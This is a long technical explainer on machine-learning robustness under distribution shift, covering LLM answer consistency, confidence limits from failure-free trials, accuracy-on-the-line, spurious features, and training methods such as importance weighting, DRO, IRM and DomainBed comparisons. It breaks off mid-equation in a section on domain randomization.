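A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its performance may vary even when nothing has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, for example with other names or a different layout.

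Every model answered every question six times. From these attempts, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would get 16 answers all right, four for each of the four questions in a family. If a model was right in all six attempts at a question, the probability that four attempts chosen at random are all right is 1. If it was right five times, the probability is 1/3, and if it was right four times, 1/15. The family's score is the product of the four probabilities, so a single wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

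| Model | Right on one try | Right in all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average of the last column is 85.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, last in the full ranking, was right 68.7% of the time on one try and got all 16 answers right 18.6% of the time.

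Some of this drop is expected, since being right 16 times is harder than being right once. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

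The variants matter because a small change in the wording or the picture could determine whether a model answered correctly. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family of four questions, it got only one wrong 61% to 85% of the time. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Four people tried each original question once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores on one try. They didn't try the variants or repeat any questions, so these results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. The models' scores also depend on the settings. With less reasoning before each answer, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for all 16 answers was 74.3% instead of 92.4%.

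### Leakage and the choice of test

A robustness score is much less informative if the training data included the test material or something very similar. To show that the LAION-C test was solvable, Li and colleagues took a model that had never been trained on its six distortions and trained it further on other photographs with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on the distorted test pictures rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%. A developer whose training data happened to include such distorted pictures would get a similar increase and might mistake it for robustness to new conditions.

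To reduce this risk, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. In the robot test, the changes were new, but some of the policies may have already been trained on the underlying tasks. If so, the measured drops in performance may partly reflect how well a policy had memorized the normal version.

The choice of test cases also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong at least once. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often models get everyday questions wrong.

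An average over many kinds of change has a similar problem, because it depends on how many changes of each kind the designers included. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 beat FastWAM by 66.7% to 55.9% when changes were in place from the start. For changes to the surroundings alone, such as clutter, colours and hidden objects, FastWAM was slightly ahead, by 84.7% to 83.9%. The second comparison is more relevant to someone whose cameras and control timing never change.

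### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails 0.1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497), and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. This is what it means to say, after 3,000 trials without a failure, that the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million trials. If one trial fails, supporting the 0.1% limit takes about 4,700 trials in total.

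Trials are often less independent than they look. If 3,000 pictures come from 30 car journeys, and the system tends to get all the pictures from a journey right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials. The limit is then 9.5%.

The limit also holds only for the distribution the trials came from. If 30 of the 3,000 independent trials took place in fog, the limit for fog alone is again 9.5%. In a town where half of all cases are foggy, the system could fail almost 5% of the time without contradicting the test. If a third of the foggy trials were at night, only ten trials combined fog and darkness, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. With no trials of that combination, the test would set no limit on the failure rate under those conditions.

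## Do good scores under familiar conditions predict good scores under new ones?

Testing a model under new conditions requires labelled data from those conditions, which developers often lack when they choose a model. They nearly always have a test set from familiar conditions. If the models that do best on that test set also do best under the new conditions, developers can use its scores as a guide.

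### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples.

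In most cases the points lay close to a straight line, provided that the researchers first applied Φ⁻¹, the function from randomized smoothing, to both accuracies. This stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 70% to 71%. The table gives the R-squared of each line, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Training data | New test data | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
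| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | the same kind with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

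On the small photographs, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line, even when it was trained on just 1% of the data.

Accuracy under new conditions can be much lower than accuracy under familiar ones and still be highly predictable from it, as it was on ImageNetV2. The Ben-David bound can't explain this predictability, because it only limits how far apart a model's two error rates can be.

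### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple yes-or-no task. Let the right answer y be 1 or −1, equally often, and let the inputs for each answer be normally distributed around y · μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w then has

familiar accuracy = Φ( w · μ / (σ‖w‖) )

Now suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. This gives

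Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + β(w · Δ) / (γσ‖w‖)

If there are many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given w, so the last term is close to 0. All linear classifiers then lie near the same line, with a slope of α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% under familiar conditions correspond to 72.2%, 87.5% and 94.8% under new ones.

The argument holds only if the spread of the data changes by the same factor in every direction. Suppose one classifier uses a feature that averages 2 or −2, depending on the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Another uses a feature that averages 0.2 or −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate. If a new sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 96.3% and the second's to 65%.

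Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. R-squared was 0.44 when they added equally strong, independent noise to every pixel value, and 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs.

The direction of the shift must also be independent of the models. This assumption fails if the shift affects the features the models rely on.

### Effective robustness

If models' accuracy under new conditions follows a line when plotted against their accuracy under familiar ones, a model can do better under new conditions simply because it is more accurate in general. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures any advantage beyond that. It is a model's accuracy under new conditions minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score under familiar conditions.

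On the line with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy under familiar conditions should reach 87.5% under new ones. If it reaches 90%, its effective robustness is 2.5 percentage points. A second model with 99% accuracy under familiar conditions and 94.8% under new ones lies on the line, so its effective robustness is 0, even though it is more accurate than the first model in both settings.

Making a model worse can raise its effective robustness. Suppose the 99% model answers half of all questions by tossing a coin. Its accuracy falls to 74.5% under familiar conditions and 72.4% under new ones. The line predicts only 67.8% for the new conditions, so the model's effective robustness is now 4.6 points. Miller and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting both accuracies. The measure is most useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general, as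 pretraining on other data sometimes does.

### Features that help in one setting and mislead in another

Suppose the shape of an object gives the right answer 85% of the time in every setting. In training, its colour gives the right answer 98% of the time, so it pays to go by colour. The table compares three models under two possible shifts:

| Answers that follow colour instead of shape | Familiar accuracy | New accuracy if colour is right 90% of the time | New accuracy if colour is right 2% of the time |
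|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 91.5% | 87.5% | 43.5% |
| All | 98% | 90% | 2% |

The models with the best scores under familiar conditions also do best in the new setting if colour is still right 90% of the time, but do worst if it is right only 2% of the time. The order reverses once colour becomes less reliable than shape, which is right 85% of the time.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with such a colour feature. A model trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy close to 99% in training and 14% in a setting where colour usually indicated the wrong answer. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate in both.

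Researchers call a feature like this colour spurious. Many training methods try to avoid spurious features, but ordinary training often does best on popular benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this reflects a flaw in the benchmarks. Most of them show a strong positive correlation between accuracy under familiar conditions and accuracy under new ones, which suggests that the shifts they test resemble the 90% column above. A model gains nothing from avoiding colour under that kind of shift, so the benchmark can't measure the benefit of avoiding it. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable benchmark needs a shift that reverses or sufficiently weakens the misleading relation.

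Real shifts sometimes reverse such features, so relying on them can do harm outside simulations too. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found negative correlations between accuracy under familiar and new conditions on several real datasets. They also warn that the relation can be curved, so that as familiar accuracy rises, accuracy under new conditions improves less and less and eventually falls. In that case, anyone who selects models by familiar accuracy will miss those that do best under new conditions.

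*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mistakes in the training labels can also make the correlation negative if the data contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. A model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to these features, and this may do little damage until the features change. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower limit on the resulting error.

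### Averages that hide failures

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also conceal a negative one over most of it. Suppose three models have familiar accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and the new test set consists of two groups of cases:

| Familiar accuracy | Group A (77% of cases) | Group B (23% of cases) | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 40% | 63% |
| 85% | 69% | 60% | 67% |
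| 90% | 68% | 80% | 71% |

Overall, the model with the best familiar score looks best, but for 77% of the cases it is the worst of the three.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in well-known benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. Their method, OODSelect, then gives every new test case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation between familiar and new accuracy as low as possible for a subset of a chosen size. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower:

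| Task | New test cases | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

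For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all cases and −0.60 over the subset.

Because the method searches for negative correlations, it is likely to find some. The researchers therefore calculated the final correlations on models that were not used in the selection. For the X-rays, they also selected cases using some families of networks and tested them on other families, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases had a correlation near 0, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

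It is less clear what the selected cases have in common. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race, some lung-lining conditions and the presence of medical devices, but most of the other datasets lack such information. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were unreliable. In a preprint, they wrote that the positive correlation is often an artifact of averaging, but in the published abstract they say only that it can be. The more cautious wording fits the results better because the subsets vary so much in size.

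### Underspecification

Two models can also score the same under familiar conditions but behave differently under new ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally good models training produces. Even the random seed can matter, a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seed can score alike on the usual test but differently on a stress test, which changes the conditions on purpose.

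The earlier example of two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in training shows how this happens. Take the model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The right answer is again x₁, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays as it was at the start:

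| Starting weights | Final weights | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

No test with x₁ = x₂ can distinguish these models, however many examples it includes. The right answer in the last column is 1, so one model's output is much closer than the other's.

This model is linear, and a single example with different values of x₁ and x₂ would determine both weights. The training data usually leave far more undetermined in a flexible model. Lin and colleagues connect underspecification with Rashomon sets, which are collections of models with nearly the same accuracy. A flexible class can contain many such models, with different curves, thresholds and interactions between features. Test data from the old hospital can't show which of them will stay accurate at a new one.

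*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a way to gauge how far a task is from having a single solution. Its method trains several models that must all fit the data but differ from one another, and counts how many it can find. A high count means that developers need more information about the task to choose well among the models.

Among the models that Miller and colleagues trained on tissue images from the WILDS collection, those with 95% accuracy under familiar conditions ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread but did not remove it. The similarity of images from the same slide or hospital may also contribute, because it makes a large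 test set behave like a much smaller one.

### Three thousand vision transformers

Architecture can affect scores under new conditions even when scores under familiar ones are almost equal. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They took 1,000 designs from each of three large networks that contain many smaller ones, and tested each design on ImageNet and eight altered or unusual versions of it.

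Within each group of 1,000, accuracy under familiar conditions varied by 1.39 percentage points on average. Accuracy under new conditions varied by 3.80 points on average and by up to 11.85 points for some shifts. More severe artificial corruptions generally produced a wider range. The designs with the best accuracy for their size under familiar conditions were generally not the best under a shift.

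This is easier to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' lines than it may seem. On a line with a slope of 0.7, raising familiar accuracy from 80% to 81.4% raises the predicted new accuracy by about 1.2 points. Small departures from the line can easily outweigh such a difference, whereas they hardly matter in a comparison between a 60% model and a 90% model. (The ranges also run from the worst to the best of 1,000 designs, so they include some chance variation.)

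The smaller networks inherited their weights from the three large ones, so each did not have to be trained separately. Ho and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such networks perform about as well as separately trained ones, but shared weights could still make the networks' errors more alike.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If unlabelled inputs from the new setting are available, they may reveal more than the familiar score alone. Three common approaches are:

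- **Confidence:** a classifier usually gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold on familiar data so that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate, 900 of 1,000 familiar answers lie above the threshold. If only 780 of 1,000 answers do in the new setting, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.
- **Agreement:** one can measure how often two models give the same answer without knowing the right one. For many shifts, agreement in the familiar and new settings also follows a line, close to the one for accuracy. The method fits this line from unlabelled data and uses it to convert a familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new setting.
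- **Stability:** neighbourhood invariance alters each new input slightly and counts how often the answer stays the same.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed ranking. The table also includes COTT, a method that compares the predicted answers in the new setting with the distribution of right answers in the familiar one:

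| New test data | ATC | Agreement | Stability | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
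| Hair colour, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

These four methods did best overall, but each failed on several datasets. Agreement gave a reversed ranking for the tissue images, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear trend in accuracy either.

Confidence can mislead in the hair colour task because most blond people in the training pictures are women. Models learn to treat being male as a sign of not being blond, so they give the wrong answer for blond men with high confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods separately on each category of an object dataset without such a misleading feature, and the failures did not recur. This suggests that the misleading feature caused the failures more than the focus on a single group did. However, there were only 180 test images of blond men, so the ranking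 of the 30 models on this group is uncertain.

A good ranking also doesn't show that any of the models is good enough. If a method estimates accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80% for models whose true accuracies are 60%, 55% and 50%, its rank correlation is still 1. Because these methods use no new labels, they can't detect a pure concept shift.

### When a familiar score is informative

Miller and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts, as they found for several collections of small photographs. A developer with older models and labelled data from a few outside hospitals can therefore check whether a line exists before relying on it for the next hospital. The slope may differ there, so the line is more useful for ranking models than for predicting their scores precisely.

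Such a ranking is reasonable under four conditions:

- **Comparable training:** the models learned from the same data in broadly the same way. A pretrained model may lie on a different line from one trained from scratch.
- **Useful features stay useful:** the shift doesn't reverse or greatly weaken a relation that the models depend on.
- **Large enough differences:** the models' familiar scores differ by more than the usual scatter around the line can hide.
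- **No hidden reversal:** the relation also holds within the groups of cases that matter for the use, such as patients with a particular condition.

Only labelled cases from the new setting can confirm that the second and fourth conditions hold there. They also measure accuracy directly, without relying on any line relating familiar scores to new ones. With 400 randomly chosen cases, an accuracy of around 87% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

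## Which training methods improve robustness?

Choosing among trained models doesn't help if none of them works under the new conditions, so researchers have also tried changing how models are trained. Some methods start from a description of the expected shift. Others make the training data more varied, so that the new conditions are more likely to resemble some of it.

### Importance weighting

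Suppose a developer has labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, Q. Under covariate shift, this is enough to estimate the risk under Q:

R_Q(f) = sum over all x of Q(x) · (average loss of f at x)  
R_Q(f) = sum over all x of P(x) · w(x) · (average loss of f at x), with w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The second line follows from multiplying and dividing by P(x). The right answers at x are the same in both settings, so the average loss at x is too, and we can estimate it from the old examples. Importance weighting therefore multiplies the loss on each training example by w(x) and leaves the rest of training unchanged.

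Suppose 10 of 1,000 training pictures show fog, but 50.5% of the pictures in use do. Each foggy picture then gets a weight of 50.5, and each of the 990 clear ones gets 0.5. Ten pictures now make up half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which ten the developer happened to collect. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (990 · 0.5² + 10 · 50.5²) ≈ 39

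The estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 39 labelled pictures taken directly from the new setting.

For larger shifts, weighting can fail. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, point out that it converges only if the average squared weight is finite. If the inputs are normally distributed with the same centre in training and in use, that average is infinite when the spread in use is more than 1.41 times the spread in training. And if an input never occurs in training, there is no example to weight.

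Developers also have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p / (1 − p). For the foggy pictures, p is about 0.98, and an estimate of 0.99 would roughly double the weight, from 49 to 99.

Under label shift the weight depends on the answer instead, w(y) = Q(y) / P(y), and a classifier's outputs can reveal it. Suppose a program flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 18% of all patients at a new hospital. If q is the share of ill patients there,

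0.9 · q + 0.1 · (1 − q) = 0.18, so q = 0.10

If half of the patients in the training data were ill but only 10% are ill where the model is used, each ill patient in the training data gets a weight of 0.2 and each healthy patient gets 1.8. Estimating the new share of ill patients from the share that a classifier flags requires a reasonably good classifier. If it flags 55% of ill and 45% of healthy patients, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

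Kouw and Loog add that, with unlimited data, weighting only helps if the class of models is too simple to contain the right rule. The earlier example of fitting a line to y = x² illustrates this. With training inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat. If all the inputs in use lie between 0 and 1, weighting produces the line x − 1/6. This reduces the average squared error in use from 0.089 to 0.006, but raises it under the training conditions from 0.089 to 0.672. A model that can represent x² would learn the same curve with or without weights. A large neural network may also fit every training example perfectly, in which case every loss is 0 and the weights don't change the total.

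### Preparing for the worst case

Importance weighting requires data from the new setting. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) only requires a set U of distributions that might occur, called the uncertainty set. It looks for the model f with the smallest worst-case risk:

minimize over f: the largest R_Q(f) for any Q in U

A common choice for U is the set of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of the training data. This distance is the smallest average amount the cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every reading of a sensor rises by 0.3, the distance is 0.3.

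A larger set covers more shifts but makes the model more cautious. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe this trade-off with upper limits on the excess loss, which is the loss in use minus the smallest loss that any model in the class could have there. If d is the distance between P and Q, then with high probability

excess loss of ERM ≤ L · d + G + sampling error  
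excess loss of DRO ≤ L · max(0, d − r) + penalty(r) + G + sampling error

Here L is the most the loss can rise when a case moves by one unit. G is the difference between the smallest achievable losses under P and Q, and no training method can change G. The penalty is the most the risk of the best model for P can rise within the radius r, so it is at most L · r.

If L is 1 and d is 0.3, the first term for ERM is 0.3. With r = 0.2, the first two terms for DRO add up to between 0.1 and 0.3. With r = 0.5, the set includes Q, so the first term for DRO is zero, but the penalty can be as high as 0.5. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for both methods, whereas many earlier results for DRO got much worse as the number of features grew.

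A lower upper limit doesn't prove that DRO does better. In Li and colleagues' own example, the task is to choose a number a between 0 and 1 that keeps the loss |1 − a · z| small, and z is always 1 in training. ERM and DRO both choose a = 1 when the DRO radius is below 1, so DRO offers no extra protection.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues study robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss and looks for the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. In the example, accepting a training loss of 0.1 gives a = 0.9. If z rises to 1.5, the loss is 0.35 instead of 0.50, but if z falls to 0.5, the loss is 0.55 instead of 0.50. Li and colleagues conclude that DRO is the better choice if the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better if the developer knows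 the direction but badly underestimates the size.

Distance is also a crude way to describe which shifts can happen. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a set large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include impossible ones, while a smaller set may leave out relevant ones. For example, a car's camera will record images in fog, which changes every pixel considerably, but it will not record every possible image that differs from a clear one by the same amount.

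Group DRO uses a more specific set, all mixtures of the groups that the developer has named. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so the method minimizes the largest group risk. Suppose one model is 95% accurate on group A and 70% on group B, and another is 88% and 84% accurate. Group DRO selects the second. If 90% of the training cases come from A, this choice lowers average accuracy from 92.5% to 87.6%, but accuracy stays at or above 84% for any mix of the two groups. The method suits changes in the proportions of known groups but does not protect against a group that nobody named.

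A general uncertainty set may achieve little, as a test on census data shows. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the original proportions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ERM was 55% accurate on average and 8% in the worst group. Standard DRO also did very badly, and for both methods the best and worst groups were more than 90 points apart. The paper's own method, a form of group DRO, did better than both. But ERM may not always be this weak. In a different test on the same census data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that an ordinary network scored 73.5 on average and 45.3 in the worst group.

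### Relations that hold in every environment

With data from several environments, such as hospitals, one can also look for relations that are the same in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for this purpose in 2019. The model consists of features Φ(x) and a final predictor v that turns them into an answer:

minimize R₁(v ∘ Φ) + … + R_k(v ∘ Φ)  
such that v is the best predictor from Φ(x) in each of the k environments

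In the earlier example, an object's shape indicates the right answer 85% of the time in every environment. Suppose its colour does so 98% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another. The best predictor using colour should be 98% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single predictor using colour is best in both. The best predictor using shape should be 85% confident in both, so shape satisfies the condition.

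If the two training environments are equally common, a model that follows colour is right 94% of the time and one that follows shape is right 85% of the time. IRM therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by nine points here, but the model stays at 85% in an environment where colour is right only 2% of the time. IRM is useful when a shift reverses or greatly weakens a misleading relation, but it needs training environments in which that relation already varies. If colour were right 98% of the time in both, colour would also satisfy IRM's condition.

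For linear models, the condition in each environment gives equations that the weights must satisfy. If the environments differ in enough ways, the only solution gives misleading features zero weight. A linear model uses the same weights for every input, so those features don't affect its predictions in new environments either.

A nonlinear model can satisfy the condition in training and still use colour elsewhere. Suppose c measures colour and is never above 1 in the training data. The feature

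Φ(x) = shape + 10 · max(0, c − 1)

equals shape for every training example, so the condition can't rule it out. In a new place where c reaches 2, colour adds 10. More environments only help if they include values of c above 1.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar gap for anchor regression and a related method, DRIG. One can use DRIG's training objective with nonlinear models, but its worst-case guarantee assumes linear relations and a linear model. They propose a method that doesn't need data from separate environments. It assumes that the right answer equals a causal function of the input, plus noise that does not depend on the function's value. The causal function's errors are then equally large, on average, for low and high predictions, so the method penalizes models whose average error size differs between the two. Other functions can also pass this check, and a single dataset can't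 confirm the causal assumption. On gene activity data from several environments, combining this penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

Domain-adversarial training goes further and aims to remove all information about the environment from the features. A second network is trained to recognize the environment from the features, while the first learns features that prevent this. The idea comes from the Ben-David bound, whose divergence term is small when the old and new inputs produce similar features. But Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) point out in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* that without data from the new setting, one can only make the training environments resemble each other, and the divergences between those environments do not appear in the original bound. They extend the bound to include these divergences, but the result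 also contains a term for the distance between the new setting and distributions related to the training environments, such as mixtures of them.

Removing differences between environments can also do harm. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 50% at another. If a training method gives the features the same distribution at both, any classifier using those features flags the same share s of patients as ill at both. Its error rate is at least |s − 0.1| at the first hospital and |s − 0.5| at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. With the original features, a classifier might have been right about nearly every patient.

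### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, papers on dozens of such methods reported improvements, but they used different networks, settings and ways of choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a common set of tests. Each dataset contains several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A model trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the one left out. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, summarize the DomainBed results as showing that carefully tuned ERM could match or beat many of the specialized methods.

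The table gives average accuracy on held-out domains. The figures for VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and those for PACS from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026):

| Method | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| CORAL (matches the averages of products of features across domains) | 78.8% | 83.5% |
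| Domain-adversarial training | 78.6% | – |
| Group DRO | 76.7% | – |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 77.4% | – |
| SAGM (seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss) | – | 86.4% |

IRM gains one point on VLCS but loses almost three on PACS. Even SAGM's gain of 2.6 points is hard to judge, because the 2025 source reports 85.5% on PACS for ERM, the simplest method. The two ERM runs on PACS therefore differ by 1.7 points, more than most of the gains in the table.

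Part of the problem is how developers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. If they choose the settings that do best on the held-out domain, they use labels they wouldn't have in practice. The VLCS figures are for settings chosen on held-back data from the training domains.

A method's gain can depend heavily on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a new method that beat all the others on three of these datasets, with average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points. For that comparison, the researchers trained only the last part of each model, on top of a fixed, pretrained network. When they trained the whole network, with photographs as the held-out domain of PACS, the new method reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

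Dong and colleagues repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with the same data splits and the same procedure for choosing settings. The table compares ERM with the best of eight specialized methods for each task, and with a model trained on the target domain itself:

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the target domain |
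|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in speech from another dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

They call the improvements marginal. That is a fair description of the second and fourth tasks, but gains of five points in the kitchens and eight for motor faults would matter to most users. It is hard to know beforehand which method will work best. MBCD came first in the kitchens but last for motor faults, behind ERM. A developer with labelled data from one spare domain can test several methods on it, and without such data ERM is a sensible default.

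These results don't refute the reasoning behind IRM, because misleading features seem to stay helpful in most such benchmarks, as noted earlier.

### Augmentation and randomized simulation

If developers know what kind of change to expect, they can often reproduce it in the training data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as darkened, blurred or rotated pictures, and keeps the original answers. The gain in accuracy can be large when the alterations match the new conditions. In the LAION-C experiment described earlier, it was 31 percentage points, and accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed high.

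A generic alteration may not help, as was the case with Mixup on VLCS. Some alterations also change the right answer. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a mirrored road sign may point the wrong way, so whoever chooses the alterations has to know which ones preserve the right answer.

Domain randomization applies the same idea to simulators. A robot that learns in a simulator with one fixed friction or motor strength may fail on a real machine, so the simulator varies these quantities at random during training. Suppose x is a deviation from the target, k is the strength of the controller's correction and g is the strength of the motor:

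x(next) = x − g · k · x

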